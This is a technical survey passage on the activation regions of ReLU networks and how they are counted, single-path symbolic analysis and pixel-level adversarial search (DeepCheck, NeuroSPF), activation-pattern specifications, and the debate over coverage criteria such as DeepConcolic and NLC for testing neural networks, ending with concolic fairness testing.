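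They then tried to increase the number of regions by training networks to memorize data. A network with three layers of 32 neurons learned MNIST with some of the labels replaced by random ones. Along lines through the origin and a training image, it had roughly 96 regions throughout, about one per neuron, and slightly more when more of the labels were random. Another network of the same size learned random labels for random points in the plane. This network had only two inputs, so the count included every region. The predicted number was 96²/2 = 4,608, and the number rose during training by no more than a small factor. Training failed with the largest amount of data to memorize.

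Counting the regions on a two-dimensional slice of a high-dimensional input space cannot give the total number of regions. A network restricted to a plane is itself a ReLU network with two inputs, so a single layer of 100 neurons has at most 5,051 regions on any plane, even if all 2¹⁰⁰ patterns are feasible in the full space. Slices can still show whether training makes the boundaries denser, and exponential folding would be visible on a plane that cuts across the folds.

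*Affine Geometry of Gaussian ReLU Networks via Conditional Kac-Rice Formulas* (Özkan and Hirsch, 2026) calculates the expected size of the boundaries between regions in a random network, and notes that with two or more inputs this does not determine the number of regions. For instance, ten parallel lines divide the plane into 11 regions, while ten lines in general position divide it into 56.

Along a line segment, the number of activation regions is one more than the number of times a neuron switches between active and inactive. Özkan and Hirsch derived a formula for this number in random networks that becomes exact, to leading order, as the layers grow wider. In one of their settings, with a single input from −1 to 1, a neuron switches an average of 0.5 times in the first layer, 0.33 times in the second and 0.23 times in the third. The formula predicts 54.3 regions for two layers of 64 neurons,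 and simulations gave 53.9.

They also measured how training changes these numbers, using data on 569 breast tumours with 30 features each. They trained networks with two layers of 64 neurons to tell malignant from benign cases, then counted phase changes on straight segments between pairs of unseen cases. Training reduced the count by 24.1% between two malignant cases and by 22.5% between two benign ones, but raised it by 18.6% between a malignant and a benign case. On segments between random points unrelated to the data, the count fell by only 4.3%. For each type of pair, the count changed in the same direction in all 50 combinations of data split and starting weights. Training therefore moved boundaries towards the space between the classes without increasing their number, at least on this dataset.

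### Exact counts for trained networks

Gaines and Bi counted every region of small trained networks, which tests the prediction without relying on slices. The networks had layers of 16 neurons and were trained to separate three clusters of artificial data. The table compares the average counts with the formula's value for a single layer that has the same total number of neurons.

| Hidden layers | Neurons | 4 inputs, counted | 4 inputs, one-layer formula | 5 inputs, counted | 5 inputs, one-layer formula |
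|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 2,517 | 2,517 | 6,885 | 6,885 |
| 2 | 32 | 42,243 | 41,449 | 269,000 | 242,825 |
| 3 | 48 | 223,000 | 213,053 | 1.78 million | 1.93 million |
| 4 | 64 | 624,000 | 679,121 | 5.03 million | 8.30 million |

The one-layer formula comes close in most rows but is too high for the deepest networks. For four layers and four inputs, Serra and colleagues' lower bound implies that some choice of weights produces at least 6 × 10¹¹ regions, about a million times as many as the trained networks had. In agreement with Hanin and Rolnick, the number of regions in the trained networks depended on the number of neurons and inputs, and the arrangement in layers made little difference.

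These counts are still large for such small networks, and larger networks quickly have too many regions to count in full. Gaines and Bi stopped after 8 million regions for a network with 128 neurons and eight inputs that predicts California house prices. The one-layer formula gives an estimated total of about 1.5 × 10¹², roughly 190,000 times as many.

### Six definitions of a region

Different papers sometimes count different things. The six definitions that Stargalla and colleagues found give four different totals for the six-neuron network above.

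| Name | What it counts | Six-neuron network |
|---|---|---|
| Activation region | Sets of inputs with the same pattern, however thin | 7 |
| Proper activation region | Only those activation regions that have full dimension | 5 |
| Convex region | The fewest convex polyhedra that fit together face to face, with one affine function on each | 4 |
| Open connected region | The largest open, connected sets with one affine function | 3 |
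| Closed connected region | The largest closed, connected sets of full dimension with one affine function | 3 |
| Affine region | The largest sets of full dimension with one affine function, connected or not | 3 |

For any network, the number never increases from one row to the next. It drops from 7 to 5 here because the patterns 100000 and 000000 occur only on rays. Feasible program paths correspond to activation regions of any dimension, while most formulas in this section count only regions of full dimension. The two counts are equal for almost all weights.

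The last three definitions differ when separate areas share an affine function. For example, the function max(0, x) + max(0, −y) − max(0, x − y) is zero on two opposite quadrants that touch only at the origin. These quadrants form two open connected regions but only one closed connected region, because the origin joins them. Areas that share an affine function form a single affine region even if they do not touch.

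Hanin and Rolnick's bound is for proper activation regions. Montúfar and colleagues counted closed connected regions, while the earlier 2013 paper counted open connected ones. Stargalla and colleagues found errors caused by mixing up definitions, including a published algorithm that counts a different kind of region from the one its author intended.

### How hard exact counting is

Stargalla and colleagues proved that counting regions exactly is #P-hard under all six definitions, even with one hidden layer. This means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula, which nobody knows how to do efficiently. The result is consistent with the simple formula for one layer, which gives the exact number only for hyperplanes in general position. The hard cases have specially arranged weights.

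One family of hard cases comes from graphs, which are sets of points joined by edges. The network has one input per point and one neuron per edge, and the neuron for the edge between u and v computes max(0, xᵤ − xᵥ). Its phase shows which of the two inputs is larger. A full-dimensional region therefore gives every edge a direction, from the larger value to the smaller. These directions never form a cycle, and every set of directions without a cycle comes from some input. A triangle has 2³ = 8 sets of directions, two of which are cycles, so its network has six regions, while the general-position formula would give eight. Counting the cycle-free sets of directions of an arbitrary graph is #P-hard.

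Even deciding whether a network with two hidden layers has more than one region is NP-complete under the last four definitions. It is trivial for activation regions, because there is more than one whenever some first-layer neuron has a nonzero weight.

The proof turns a logical formula with n variables into a network with n inputs. The first layer computes penalties. One is the distance of each input from the nearer of 0 and 1, and another is 1 for each clause of the formula that a given assignment of zeros and ones violates. A single neuron in the second layer outputs

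max(0, ε − total penalty), with ε = 1/(n + 1).

If some assignment satisfies the formula, the penalty at that assignment is zero and the network outputs ε. If no assignment does, the penalty is at least ε everywhere, because a violated clause adds to it near any assignment and distance from 0 and 1 adds to it at all other inputs. The network therefore outputs 0 on every input and has a single linear region. The construction also shows that it is NP-hard to decide whether a given neuron can ever be active, even though a linear program can check any one complete pattern quickly.

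Stargalla and colleagues proved that even estimating the number of linear regions to within a factor of 2ⁿ is NP-hard for networks with n inputs and three or more hidden layers, again under the last four definitions. For networks with one hidden layer, it is not known whether an efficient method can estimate the number to within a reasonable factor.

Time is a bigger obstacle than memory when counting activation regions. A program can go through all 2ᴺ phase vectors, test each for feasibility with linear programs, and keep only a running total. Algorithms that move from each region to its neighbours avoid most of the infeasible vectors but still have to visit every region.

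## Analysing the single path that one input takes

An engineer who already has an input can avoid path explosion by following only the path that input takes. Running the network on the input determines whether each ReLU is active or inactive, so the analysis never forks, however many other patterns are feasible. The run yields the path condition and the affine functions that hold throughout the input's activation region.

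### Carrying coefficients along the path

A standard concolic tool could build these expressions, but Gopinath and colleagues warn that this can take a long time even for one path. The constraints are simple in principle but so long that they strain an SMT solver even with a single symbolic variable. DeepCheck therefore replaces the symbolic expressions with arrays of numbers.

DeepCheck stores an array alongside each neuron's value, with one coefficient per input. The array for input j starts with 1 in position j and 0 everywhere else. At each later neuron, DeepCheck takes the weighted sum of the previous layer's arrays, using the same weights as for the values. It keeps this sum if the neuron is on and sets every entry to zero if the neuron is off.

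In the six-neuron network from the earlier sections, the input (1, 2) gives neuron 1 the array (1, 0) and neuron 2 the array (0, 1). Neuron 3 is off, so its array is (0, 0). Neuron 4 subtracts neuron 1's array from neuron 2's and gets (−1, 1), neuron 5 copies (0, 1), and neuron 6 has (0, 0). The output n₄ − n₅ + n₆ has the array (−1, 0), which stands for −x, the function listed earlier for this pattern.

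Gopinath and colleagues tested DeepCheck on a small classifier of MNIST digits. It has four layers of ten neurons, the last of which gives the scores, and its accuracy is 92%. After one run, the score for each digit is a linear expression in the 784 pixels. DeepCheck uses the coefficients for the predicted digit to rank the pixels in three ways:

- *co* ranks them by the coefficient itself.
- *abs* ranks them by its absolute value.
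- *coi* ranks them by the coefficient times the pixel's value in this image.

For one image of a 3, *co* ranked pixel 742 first, with a coefficient of 1.137. This pixel is in the second-to-last row, where MNIST images are normally blank, and it was not among the top pixels under *coi*. The *coi* ranking followed the shape of the digit most closely.

A pixel's coefficient is also the derivative of the score with respect to that pixel. Gopinath, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Symbolic Execution for Importance Analysis and Adversarial Generation in Neural Networks* that any gradient-based method could supply the ranking. Symbolic execution adds the path condition, which gives the limits within which the linear expression is exact.

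### Searching for another label on the same path

To attack an image, DeepCheck makes one or two pixels symbolic and keeps the others at their original values. It then gives Z3, an SMT solver, three sets of constraints: every ReLU keeps its phase, some other digit gets the highest score, and the symbolic pixels stay within the permitted range.

With one symbolic pixel X, each ReLU condition has the form B + C·X > 0 or B + C·X ≤ 0. If C is not zero, the condition is an upper or lower limit on X, so the path condition reduces to an interval containing the pixel's original value. With two symbolic pixels, the path condition describes a convex region of the plane.

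The image of the 3 had a single attackable pixel, meaning one whose value can change the label without changing the activation pattern. Turning it black made the network classify the image as an 8. The pixel was 21st in the *coi* ranking, while a scan from the top left corner needed 346 tries to find it. Of the 741 possible pairs among the top 39 pixels, 93 allowed an attack; 38 of these included the pixel already found and 55 did not.

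They repeated the search on one training image of each digit:

| Digit | Attackable pixels | Tries, linear scan | Tries, *coi* ranking | Attacks among 741 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 244 | 1 | 548 |
| 1 | 4 | 489 | 6 | 198 |
| 2 | 1 | 516 | 19 | 48 |
| 3 | 1 | 346 | 21 | 93 |
| 4 | 6 | 71 | 1 | 260 |
| 5 | 36 | 103 | 1 | 463 |
| 6 | 1 | 486 | 2 | 287 |
| 7 | 47 | 156 | 1 | 651 |
| 8 | 2 | 211 | 19 | 111 |
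| 9 | 3 | 240 | 13 | 171 |

The linear scan is a weak baseline because it starts in the blank margin at the top of the image. If k pixels are attackable, trying pixels in random order would take 785/(k + 1) tries on average to find one, which is about 16 for the 7 and 392 for the 3. The ranking still does better than random order on all ten images. However, a shortlist can miss attacks, as it did for the 7, where the top 10% of pixels contained fewer than half of the attackable ones.

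Gopinath and colleagues also attacked a network that labels film reviews as positive or negative. The network represents each word as a vector of 30 numbers, so they made every number in the vectors of the highest-ranked words symbolic. The solver's answer was rarely the vector of a real word, so they substituted the nearest real word and ran the network again. In one negative review, replacing "irritating" with "stupid" and "this" with "mode" changed the label to positive. Substituting the nearest word can move the input onto another path, and some solutions no longer worked afterwards. Choosing words by rank required fewer changes than choosing at random in seven of eleven reviews, and more in the other four.

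### Errors inside an activation region

DeepCheck's attacks show that a correctly classified image and a misclassified one can lie in the same activation region. The network compares the scores only after the last ReLU, so the boundary between two labels can cut through a region.

*NNrepair* (Usman, Gopinath and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of a network with two inputs and four ReLUs. The network correctly assigns class 1 to the input (0, 1). It should also assign class 1 to the nearby input (0.6, 1), but its scores there are 5.91 for class 0 and 5.62 for class 1. All four ReLUs are on for both inputs. Raising one weight in the last layer from 1.5 to 1.6 lifts the class 1 score to 5.95 and corrects the answer without changing any ReLU's phase.

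A test method that looks only for new activation patterns can miss the error at (0.6, 1) once it has tried (0, 1), because both inputs have the same pattern. Common attacks can also miss such errors. Gopinath and colleagues attacked the same image of a 3 with the fast gradient sign method, which shifts many pixels at once in the direction that most increases the network's error. The attack changed almost every pixel of the digit, and the altered image had a very different activation pattern.

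### What one path leaves open

When Z3 finds no solution, Gopinath and colleagues describe the result as a proof that the network is robust to changes in the chosen pixels, but the proof covers only changes that leave every ReLU in its original phase. A larger change to the same pixels may switch a ReLU to its other phase and produce a different label.

Suppose an output above 0 from the six-neuron network counts as an error. If we start from the input (1, 2), keep x at 1 and make y symbolic, the path condition becomes y > 1. The output on this path is always −1, so the solver finds no error there. But at y = −1 the network takes another path and returns 1, which is an error.

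Analysing a single path is enough to answer a verification query only when the whole input region X lies inside one activation region. An LP solver can check this by looking for a point in X that violates any of the path's ReLU inequalities. It may find none if X is a very small region around one image. For a larger X, the analysis has to reach other paths, for instance by negating one of the inequalities, as a concolic tester does.

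### Running networks in a Java symbolic executor

*NeuroSPF* (Usman, Noller and colleagues, 2021) adapts Symbolic PathFinder (SPF), an existing symbolic executor for Java programs, whereas DeepCheck was purpose-built. NeuroSPF translates a Keras network into Java, where each ReLU layer becomes a loop containing an if-statement.

The translation alone was not enough, because SPF interprets Java instructions in its own virtual machine, and reading the weight files there is extremely slow. NeuroSPF moves this work into "peer classes", which run directly on the ordinary Java virtual machine. The table gives the time in seconds to classify 100 images, with a limit of one hour.

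| Network | Keras | Translated Java | Plain SPF | NeuroSPF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 96% accuracy | 0.1 | 0.2 | timed out | 34.1 |
| MNIST, 100% accuracy | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2,424.3 | 43.3 |
| CIFAR-10 (colour photographs), 87% accuracy | 0.1 | 4.2 | timed out | 1,908.1 |

These times show that the executor can run the networks, but not how well symbolic analysis scales. Usman and colleagues give one demonstration of symbolic analysis, in which they made one pixel of an image of an 8 symbolic and asserted that the label must remain 8. After 54 seconds, the tool found that raising the pixel from 0 to 218 changes the label to 9. One symbolic pixel confines the input to a line, and the region counts in the previous section suggest that a line crosses relatively few activation regions. Usman and colleagues expect that making all inputs symbolic would not scale without special heuristics.

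### Patterns as preconditions

A complete activation pattern may describe little more than the input it came from. *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) therefore fixes the phases of only some neurons and leaves the rest free. If σ is such a partial pattern and P is a property of the output, the aim is to prove that

for every input **x**, if **x** satisfies σ, then f(**x**) satisfies P.

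The pattern is then a precondition for P. Its support is the share of inputs that satisfy it, measured in practice by counting examples in a dataset.

The paper illustrates this with a network that has inputs x₁ and x₂ and two layers of two ReLUs:

- a = max(0, x₁ − x₂), b = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
- c = max(0, 0.5a − 0.2b), d = max(0, −0.5a + 0.1b)

The scores are c − d for class 1 and d − c for class 2. The input (1, −1) turns a and c on and b and d off, and receives class 1. The conditions on c and d can be dropped, because whenever a is on and b is off, 0.5a is positive, so c is on, d is off and the input receives class 1. The precondition is therefore x₁ > x₂ and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0. Each of these conditions is necessary, since the input (4, 3) turns a on but receives class 2, and the input (−1, 0) turns b off but makes both scores zero.

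The general procedure starts from the complete pattern of one input. It frees whole layers, letting their neurons take either phase, beginning with the last layer and continuing until the property no longer holds for every matching input. It then restores the layer that caused the failure and tries to free that layer's neurons one by one. Each step needs a proof, and a single linear program is no longer enough once some neurons are free. The researchers used Reluplex, a solver designed for ReLU networks, and needed at most one call per layer plus one per neuron in the widest layer.

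A method that needs less computation records which neurons in one layer are on for many inputs, then trains a decision tree to predict the output property from these records. Each branch of the tree gives a candidate partial pattern, and Reluplex can then try to prove that every input with that pattern has the property. If the proof fails, the counterexample is an input with the same partial pattern but a different label.

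On one of the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, with six layers of 50 ReLUs, this method found a pattern in the fifth layer for the advice "clear of conflict". The pattern covered 109,417 of 384,221 recorded inputs. Reluplex could prove the rule only once the pattern included more neurons.

Such a pattern can also split a hard proof in two. To show that every input in a set A leads to an output in B, one can prove that every input in A satisfies the pattern σ, and that every input satisfying σ leads to an output in B. For one requirement, this reduced the proof time from 31 minutes to 7, although the pattern had to be strengthened until it fixed 48 of the layer's 50 neurons. A second requirement had timed out after 12 hours. When the proof was divided into parallel jobs based on the activation patterns of known inputs, the longest job took 2 hours and 10 minutes, though the total computation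 time was larger.

### Later uses of partial patterns

*Prophecy* (2025) turned this method into a tool and allowed conditions on a neuron's value as well as its phase. It proved one rule for the digit 5 in 15 seconds, but that rule nearly restates its conclusion. In the final layer, which has one neuron per digit, the rule requires the neuron for 5 to exceed 2,202.6 and caps eight of the other nine below that value. For a harder rule, which used phases in the previous layer to predict the digit 2, the solver ruled out six of the nine wrong labels in 20 minutes and timed out on the other three. Both attempts considered only inputs within the range of the supporting training images.

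The researchers also extracted rules from CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, but did not try to prove them. A rule for predicting CLIP's mistakes was right every time on the training data but only 36% of the time on new images.

In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) looked for one pattern that describes a whole class. They selected the neurons that had the same phase for at least 99% of the training images of a digit. For the digit 1, they proved that the network gives the label 1 to every possible input with the resulting pattern. The pattern covered 959 of the 1,135 test images of a 1. When they required the same phase for every training image of a 1, the pattern had fewer neurons and covered 1,124 of the test images, but some inputs with that pattern no longer got the label 1.

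Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, removed neurons from such patterns as long as a verifier could still prove the property. For the digit 0, this shortened the pattern from 751 neurons to 480 and raised its coverage of test images from 71.5% to 98.8%. The process took 751 calls to the verifier. For VGG-19, a large image classifier, they could only estimate the patterns because verification was infeasible.

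NNrepair (Usman et al.) uses partial patterns as targets for repair. It runs the network on a misclassified input, keeps the input concrete and treats some weights in one layer as symbolic. The values entering that layer are known numbers, so each pre-activation is linear in the weight changes. A solver then looks for changes that give the layer the pattern typical of the correct class. In the best cases, NNrepair raised accuracy by 45.56 percentage points on poisoned data and 10.40 points on adversarial images, but only 0.20 points on ordinary data.

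The most recent work uses the path of one input to guide a search over many paths. *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues, 2026) computes conditions on the input that guarantee a given class. The method fixes some neurons in the phases they have at a sample input, which reduces the solver's work but can make the resulting condition less general. For other neurons, the solver tries the sample's phase first but can still switch to the other one. This combination produced explanations for deep networks that earlier logic-based methods could not handle.

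## Concolic testing and the coverage it aims for

A concolic tester can move from one activation pattern to another by flipping a phase in the path condition and solving for a new input. Repeating this for every pattern of a large network would take far too long. DeepConcolic, the tool presented in *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2018), instead builds a set of tests to meet a list of coverage requirements, such as switching on every neuron at least once. For a network with N ReLUs, covering every neuron gives N requirements, compared with up to 2ᴺ activation patterns.

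### How DeepConcolic generates a test

The requirements are formulas in linear arithmetic about one or two inputs. To cover every neuron, DeepConcolic uses one formula for each hidden neuron i:

there is an input **x** for which neuron i is active.

A test suite satisfies the formula if one of its tests can serve as **x**. Coverage is the share of formulas that the suite satisfies. Computing this share is quick, but deciding whether any suite could satisfy a given formula is NP-complete. Full coverage is impossible if some neurons are never active on any input.

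DeepConcolic can start from a single test. At each step, it runs the network on the whole suite and looks for the test that comes closest to satisfying an unmet requirement. For neuron coverage, it picks the test and not-yet-activated neuron with the highest pre-activation, after multiplying each pre-activation by a constant for the neuron's layer to correct for differences in scale. If pre-activations go down to −10 in one layer and −100 in the next, a value of −2 in the later layer is relatively closer to zero than −1 in the earlier one.

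Suppose the tool picks the test **t** and a neuron n in layer k that is inactive for **t**. It then solves a linear program for a new input **x**, minimizing a distance d under these constraints:

- **g**ₗ = **W**ₗ**z**ₗ₋₁ + **b**ₗ for every layer l from 1 to k, where **z**₀ = **x**
- gᵢ ≥ 0 and zᵢ = gᵢ for every neuron i before layer k that is active for **t**
- gᵢ < 0 and zᵢ = 0 for every neuron i before layer k that is inactive for **t**
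- gₙ ≥ 0 for the target neuron
- −d ≤ xⱼ − tⱼ ≤ d for every input coordinate j

As before, **g** stands for pre-activations and **z** for the outputs of a layer. DeepConcolic counts a pre-activation of zero as active. The last constraint makes d the largest change to any coordinate, known as the L∞ distance. The program leaves out the other neurons of layer k and all later layers, because they cannot affect gₙ.

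Fixing the phases of earlier neurons reduces the search to one linear program, but that program excludes any input that activates the neuron through a different combination of those phases.

The six-neuron network from the earlier sections shows how this happens. Suppose neuron 4 is still uncovered and the suite contains (−1, −0.5) and (2, 1). Neuron 4 has a pre-activation of −0.5 at (−1, −0.5) and −1 at (2, 1), so DeepConcolic starts from (−1, −0.5). The first-layer phases there are off, off and on. They force y to be negative and make the pre-activation of neuron 4 equal to y, so the linear program has no solution. The nearby input (−1, 0.5) does activate neuron 4, but it switches neuron 2 on and neuron 3 off. If DeepConcolic starts from (2, 1) instead, the linear program keeps the first-layer phases and returns (1.5, 1.5), which activates neuron 4.

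DeepConcolic keeps a solution as a new test only if it is valid, meaning that it lies within a set distance of an input whose correct label is known, such as a training image. Otherwise it tries again, and it gives up on the requirement when its computing budget runs out.

A robustness oracle then decides whether the network has passed each test in the finished suite. It compares the network's label for the test with its label for the nearest reference input. If the labels differ, the test is an adversarial example, meaning that a small change to the input has changed the network's answer. This comparison relies on the assumption that inputs this close together should have the same label, so the choice of distance matters.

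### Criteria adapted from software testing

Neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons that at least one test activates. The testing tool DeepXplore introduced it in 2017, and its developers compared neurons to the statements of a program. Statement coverage itself is of little use for networks because a single input runs essentially every line of the code. DeepConcolic counts a neuron as active when its ReLU is on, while other tools require its output to exceed a chosen threshold.

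Neuron coverage is a weak requirement. In the six-neuron network, the tests (1, 2) and (1, −1) together activate all six neurons but produce only two of the seven feasible patterns. Neuron 1 is on in both tests, so its "off" phase remains untested. Branch coverage of the equivalent program would require both outcomes of every if-statement. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, note that a few training inputs can be enough for 100% neuron coverage, and *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) reports that unusual behaviour can still appear after full coverage is reached.

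Sign-sign coverage adapts a stricter criterion, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which avionics standards prescribe for the most critical software. MC/DC treats the outcome of a test in a program as a decision that depends on several conditions, and requires evidence that each condition can affect the decision independently. In *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, the example is the decision "(a > 3 or b = 0) and c ≠ 4", for which four tests suffice:

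| Test | a > 3 | b = 0 | c ≠ 4 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | false | true | false | false |
| 2 | true | false | true | true |
| 3 | false | false | true | false |
| 4 | false | true | true | true |

Tests 2 and 3 differ only in whether a > 3, tests 3 and 4 only in whether b = 0, and tests 1 and 4 only in whether c ≠ 4. Each of these changes reverses the decision.

In a network, the decision is a neuron's phase, and the conditions are the phases of the neurons in the layer before it. Two tests cover a pair of neurons (i, j) in adjacent layers if i and j both change phase between the tests while every other neuron in i's layer keeps its phase. DeepConcolic searches for such tests with a linear program that flips the phases of i and j and fixes the phases of the rest of i's layer and all earlier layers.

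The resemblance to MC/DC is incomplete because a ReLU can change its output without changing phase. In an example from the same paper, a second-layer neuron has weights 2, −7 and 1 and no bias. One input produces first-layer outputs of (0.4, 0, 0) and a second-layer pre-activation of 0.8, and another produces (0, 2, 0) and −14. Only the first neuron in the first layer changes phase, because the middle neuron's pre-activation is exactly zero for the first input, which counts as active. The two inputs therefore cover the pair made up of the first neuron and the second-layer neuron, but the middle neuron caused the second-layer neuron to change phase. If only the first neuron's output had fallen to zero, the second-layer pre-activation would have been 0 and that neuron would have stayed active. The paper defines three further criteria that also account for changes in value.

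Neuron boundary coverage requires a test suite to push each neuron below its lower bound and above its upper bound, which are usually the lowest and highest values it reached on the training data. The closest equivalent for programs is boundary-value testing, in which testers try inputs at and just beyond the edges of the expected range. DeepConcolic searches for an input that pushes a neuron past one of its bounds while keeping the starting test's whole activation pattern, so the search stays within one activation region.

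### What DeepConcolic achieved

Sun and colleagues compared DeepConcolic with DeepXplore on networks trained on MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. Each tool started from one randomly chosen image, and the results are averages over at least ten runs. DeepConcolic measured distance either by the largest change to any pixel (L∞) or by the number of pixels changed (L₀). A linear program cannot express L₀, so DeepConcolic used a global optimization method for that distance.

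| Neuron coverage | DeepConcolic, L∞ | DeepConcolic, L₀ | DeepXplore, three modes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.60% | 95.91% | 80.77% to 82.68% |
| CIFAR-10 | 84.98% | 98.63% | 77.56% to 83.25% |

The experiments had a 12-hour time limit, but DeepXplore finished in seconds. Starting from one image also favoured DeepConcolic, because DeepXplore is designed to work from a larger set.

The next table gives the share of generated tests that were adversarial. An adversarial test had to be within an L∞ distance of 0.3 from a reference image, where the smallest possible change to a pixel is 1/255, or differ from it in at most 100 pixels (L₀ distance).

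| Criterion | MNIST, L∞ | CIFAR-10, L∞ | MNIST, L₀ | CIFAR-10, L₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 13.93% | 0.79% | 0.53% | 5.59% |
| Sign-sign coverage | 0.02% | 0.36% | not run | not run |
| Boundary coverage | 0.20% | 7.71% | 0.09% | 4.13% |

Some of these adversarial examples differed from a reference image by the smallest possible amount, a single pixel or 1/255. The rows are not directly comparable, because the searches for sign-sign and boundary coverage started from 1,000 images and targeted only some of the neurons. Across the columns, neuron coverage on MNIST was nearly the same under both distances, but the share of adversarial tests was 26 times as high under L∞. Coverage alone is therefore a poor predictor of how many errors a suite will find.

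DeepConcolic can also work towards requirements that do not involve phases. One is to find two inputs in a small region whose outputs differ by more than c times the distance between the inputs. Around one MNIST image, the ratio of output difference to input distance was at most 3.23 across a million random pairs, while DeepConcolic found a pair with a ratio of 10.38. Its search tried steps in different directions, without encoding any path as constraints.

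*Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks* (Berthier, Sun and colleagues, 2021) describes a later version of the tool that can also generate tests using gradients or random mutations. This version can aim to cover features the network has learned as well as individual neurons, but it still handles only feedforward networks.

### Does coverage indicate quality?

Coverage-guided testing is based on the assumption that exercising more of a network's internal behaviour will reveal more of its errors. Li and colleagues challenged this in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019). Coverage criteria divide a network's behaviour into many small parts, and in preliminary experiments they found adversarial examples throughout these parts, while natural inputs were sparse. They concluded that the errors credited to high coverage more likely came from search methods designed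 to find adversarial examples.

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, tested the assumption on a larger scale. They took two standard attacks, projected gradient descent (PGD) and Carlini-Wagner, and added a term that rewards even activation across a layer. Strengthening this term makes the attack switch on more neurons. They generated 2,095 suites of 100 images each for eight networks, six that classify images and two that steer a car, and measured neuron coverage at four activation thresholds. Eight networks, two attacks and four thresholds gave 64 correlations for each measure of quality:

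| Measure of quality | Strong positive correlation with coverage | Negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of images that fool the network | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| How natural the images look | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| How evenly the predictions spread over the classes | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

Here "strong" means a correlation of at least 0.7. Most correlations with the share of successful attacks were weak, whether positive or negative, so the results show an erratic relationship more than a harmful one. Part of the harm may also come from the method, because the added term competes with the attack's objective of fooling the network. As the term's weight rose from 0 to 100,000, the average success rate fell from 65% to 35%. These results are evidence against raising coverage for its own sake, but they do not show that test suites that reach high coverage in other ways are worse. Harel-Canada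 and colleagues stress that they found a lack of correlation and do not consider neuron coverage useless. They add that researchers have raised the same doubt about code coverage in ordinary programs.

Yan, Tao and colleagues reached a similar result in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (2020) by generating tests with a coverage-guided tool and retraining networks on them. According to the summary in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), the networks did not improve in line with coverage, and PGD was more effective than the coverage-guided tool. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) found that many existing metrics are not sensitive to a test suite's functional diversity or its ability to find defects. It describes plans to develop metrics based on activation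 patterns instead.

A separate team, Yan et al. (2020), assessed structural coverage more favourably. They found that it complements measures that do not depend on a network's structure, and they identified situations in which each is useful. These findings support using coverage as one signal among several.

*Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) points out that high neuron coverage may only mean that a test set has the same biases as the training set. If both sets lack a feature that matters in practice, the network may have no neuron for it, and no coverage metric, however good, will reveal the gap.

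The debate has since turned to what coverage should measure. In 2023, Yuan and colleagues proposed NeuraL Coverage (NLC), which uses the continuous outputs of neurons instead of a threshold. For each layer of m neurons, NLC takes the covariance matrix of their outputs over the test suite, adds up the absolute values of its entries and divides by m². Coverage is the sum of these values over all layers, so a suite scores highly if it makes neuron outputs vary widely, separately or together.

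Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, object that the NLC score can fall when a tester adds tests. If two tests give a neuron the outputs 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding tests with outputs 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. Yuan and colleagues had avoided such drops by ignoring any test that does not increase the score, but then the score depends on the order of the tests. Starting with 5 and −5 gives a score of 62.5, while starting with 10 and −10 gives 100. In experiments on real networks, the order changed the score by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so testers have no target score at which to stop. Criteria with thresholds avoid these problems, because a neuron stays covered once it has been covered.

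Kim and colleagues also dispute the evidence in NLC's favour. Yuan and colleagues had assumed that a good criterion should give a set of adversarial examples a higher score than an ordinary test set. Kim and colleagues reply that coverage is different from the ability to reveal faults, since a single test that crashes a program usually covers less code than a full suite that passes. This reply also weakens Harel-Canada and colleagues' case, because a measure of thoroughness need not track the success of attacks. But it does not explain why a tester should want more coverage if more coverage does not lead to more errors found or better networks.

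### Coverage research since the dispute

Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, reviewed 89 papers published between October 2017 and April 2025. They linked a 2021 dip in publications to doubts about coverage criteria, and found that output grew again from 2022 as researchers tried other approaches. Some newer criteria follow chains of neurons through several layers, and others count only the neurons an interpretability method identifies as important for the decision. The survey still lists the relationship between structural coverage and the goals of testing as an open problem.

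Work on language models is sparse, and Guo and colleagues report that coverage research rarely deals with generative models. The survey's only criterion for Transformers is MNCOVER, from 2022. It divides the range of each value in the attention layers into sections and, after filtering out less relevant words and word pairs, counts how many sections a test suite reaches. *Concolixir* (Chen, Hong and Yu, 2026) instead uses a language model to suggest inputs that help a concolic tester cover more lines of ordinary Python programs.

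### Concolic testing for fairness

Concolic testing doesn't need a coverage criterion if the tester has a specific error to look for. In *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models*, Huang, Hong and Yu (2025) searched for unfairness witnesses, which are pairs of valid inputs that receive different labels even though they differ only in protected attributes, such as race, age or sex.

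PyCT is a concolic tester for Python programs, which *Influence-Guided Concolic Testing of Transformer Robustness* (2025) later extended to Transformers. It replaces chosen input values with objects that carry both a number and a symbolic expression, and queues the untried branches for the solver. In one small example, the input is (0, 5) and the first value is protected. PyCT makes that value symbolic, and the solver returns 6. The labels for (0, 5) and (6, 5) differ, so the pair is a witness that the label depends on the protected value.

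Huang and colleagues ran this search on 25 benchmark networks, with up to 1,500 starting inputs per network in 30 parallel processes. PyCT found witnesses for 23 networks, and Fairify, a fairness verifier, found them for 19. Only PyCT succeeded on five of the networks, and only Fairify succeeded on one. The comparison is imperfect because Fairify had a limit of 1,800 seconds per network, while PyCT's recorded time exceeded that on two of the five networks where only it succeeded.

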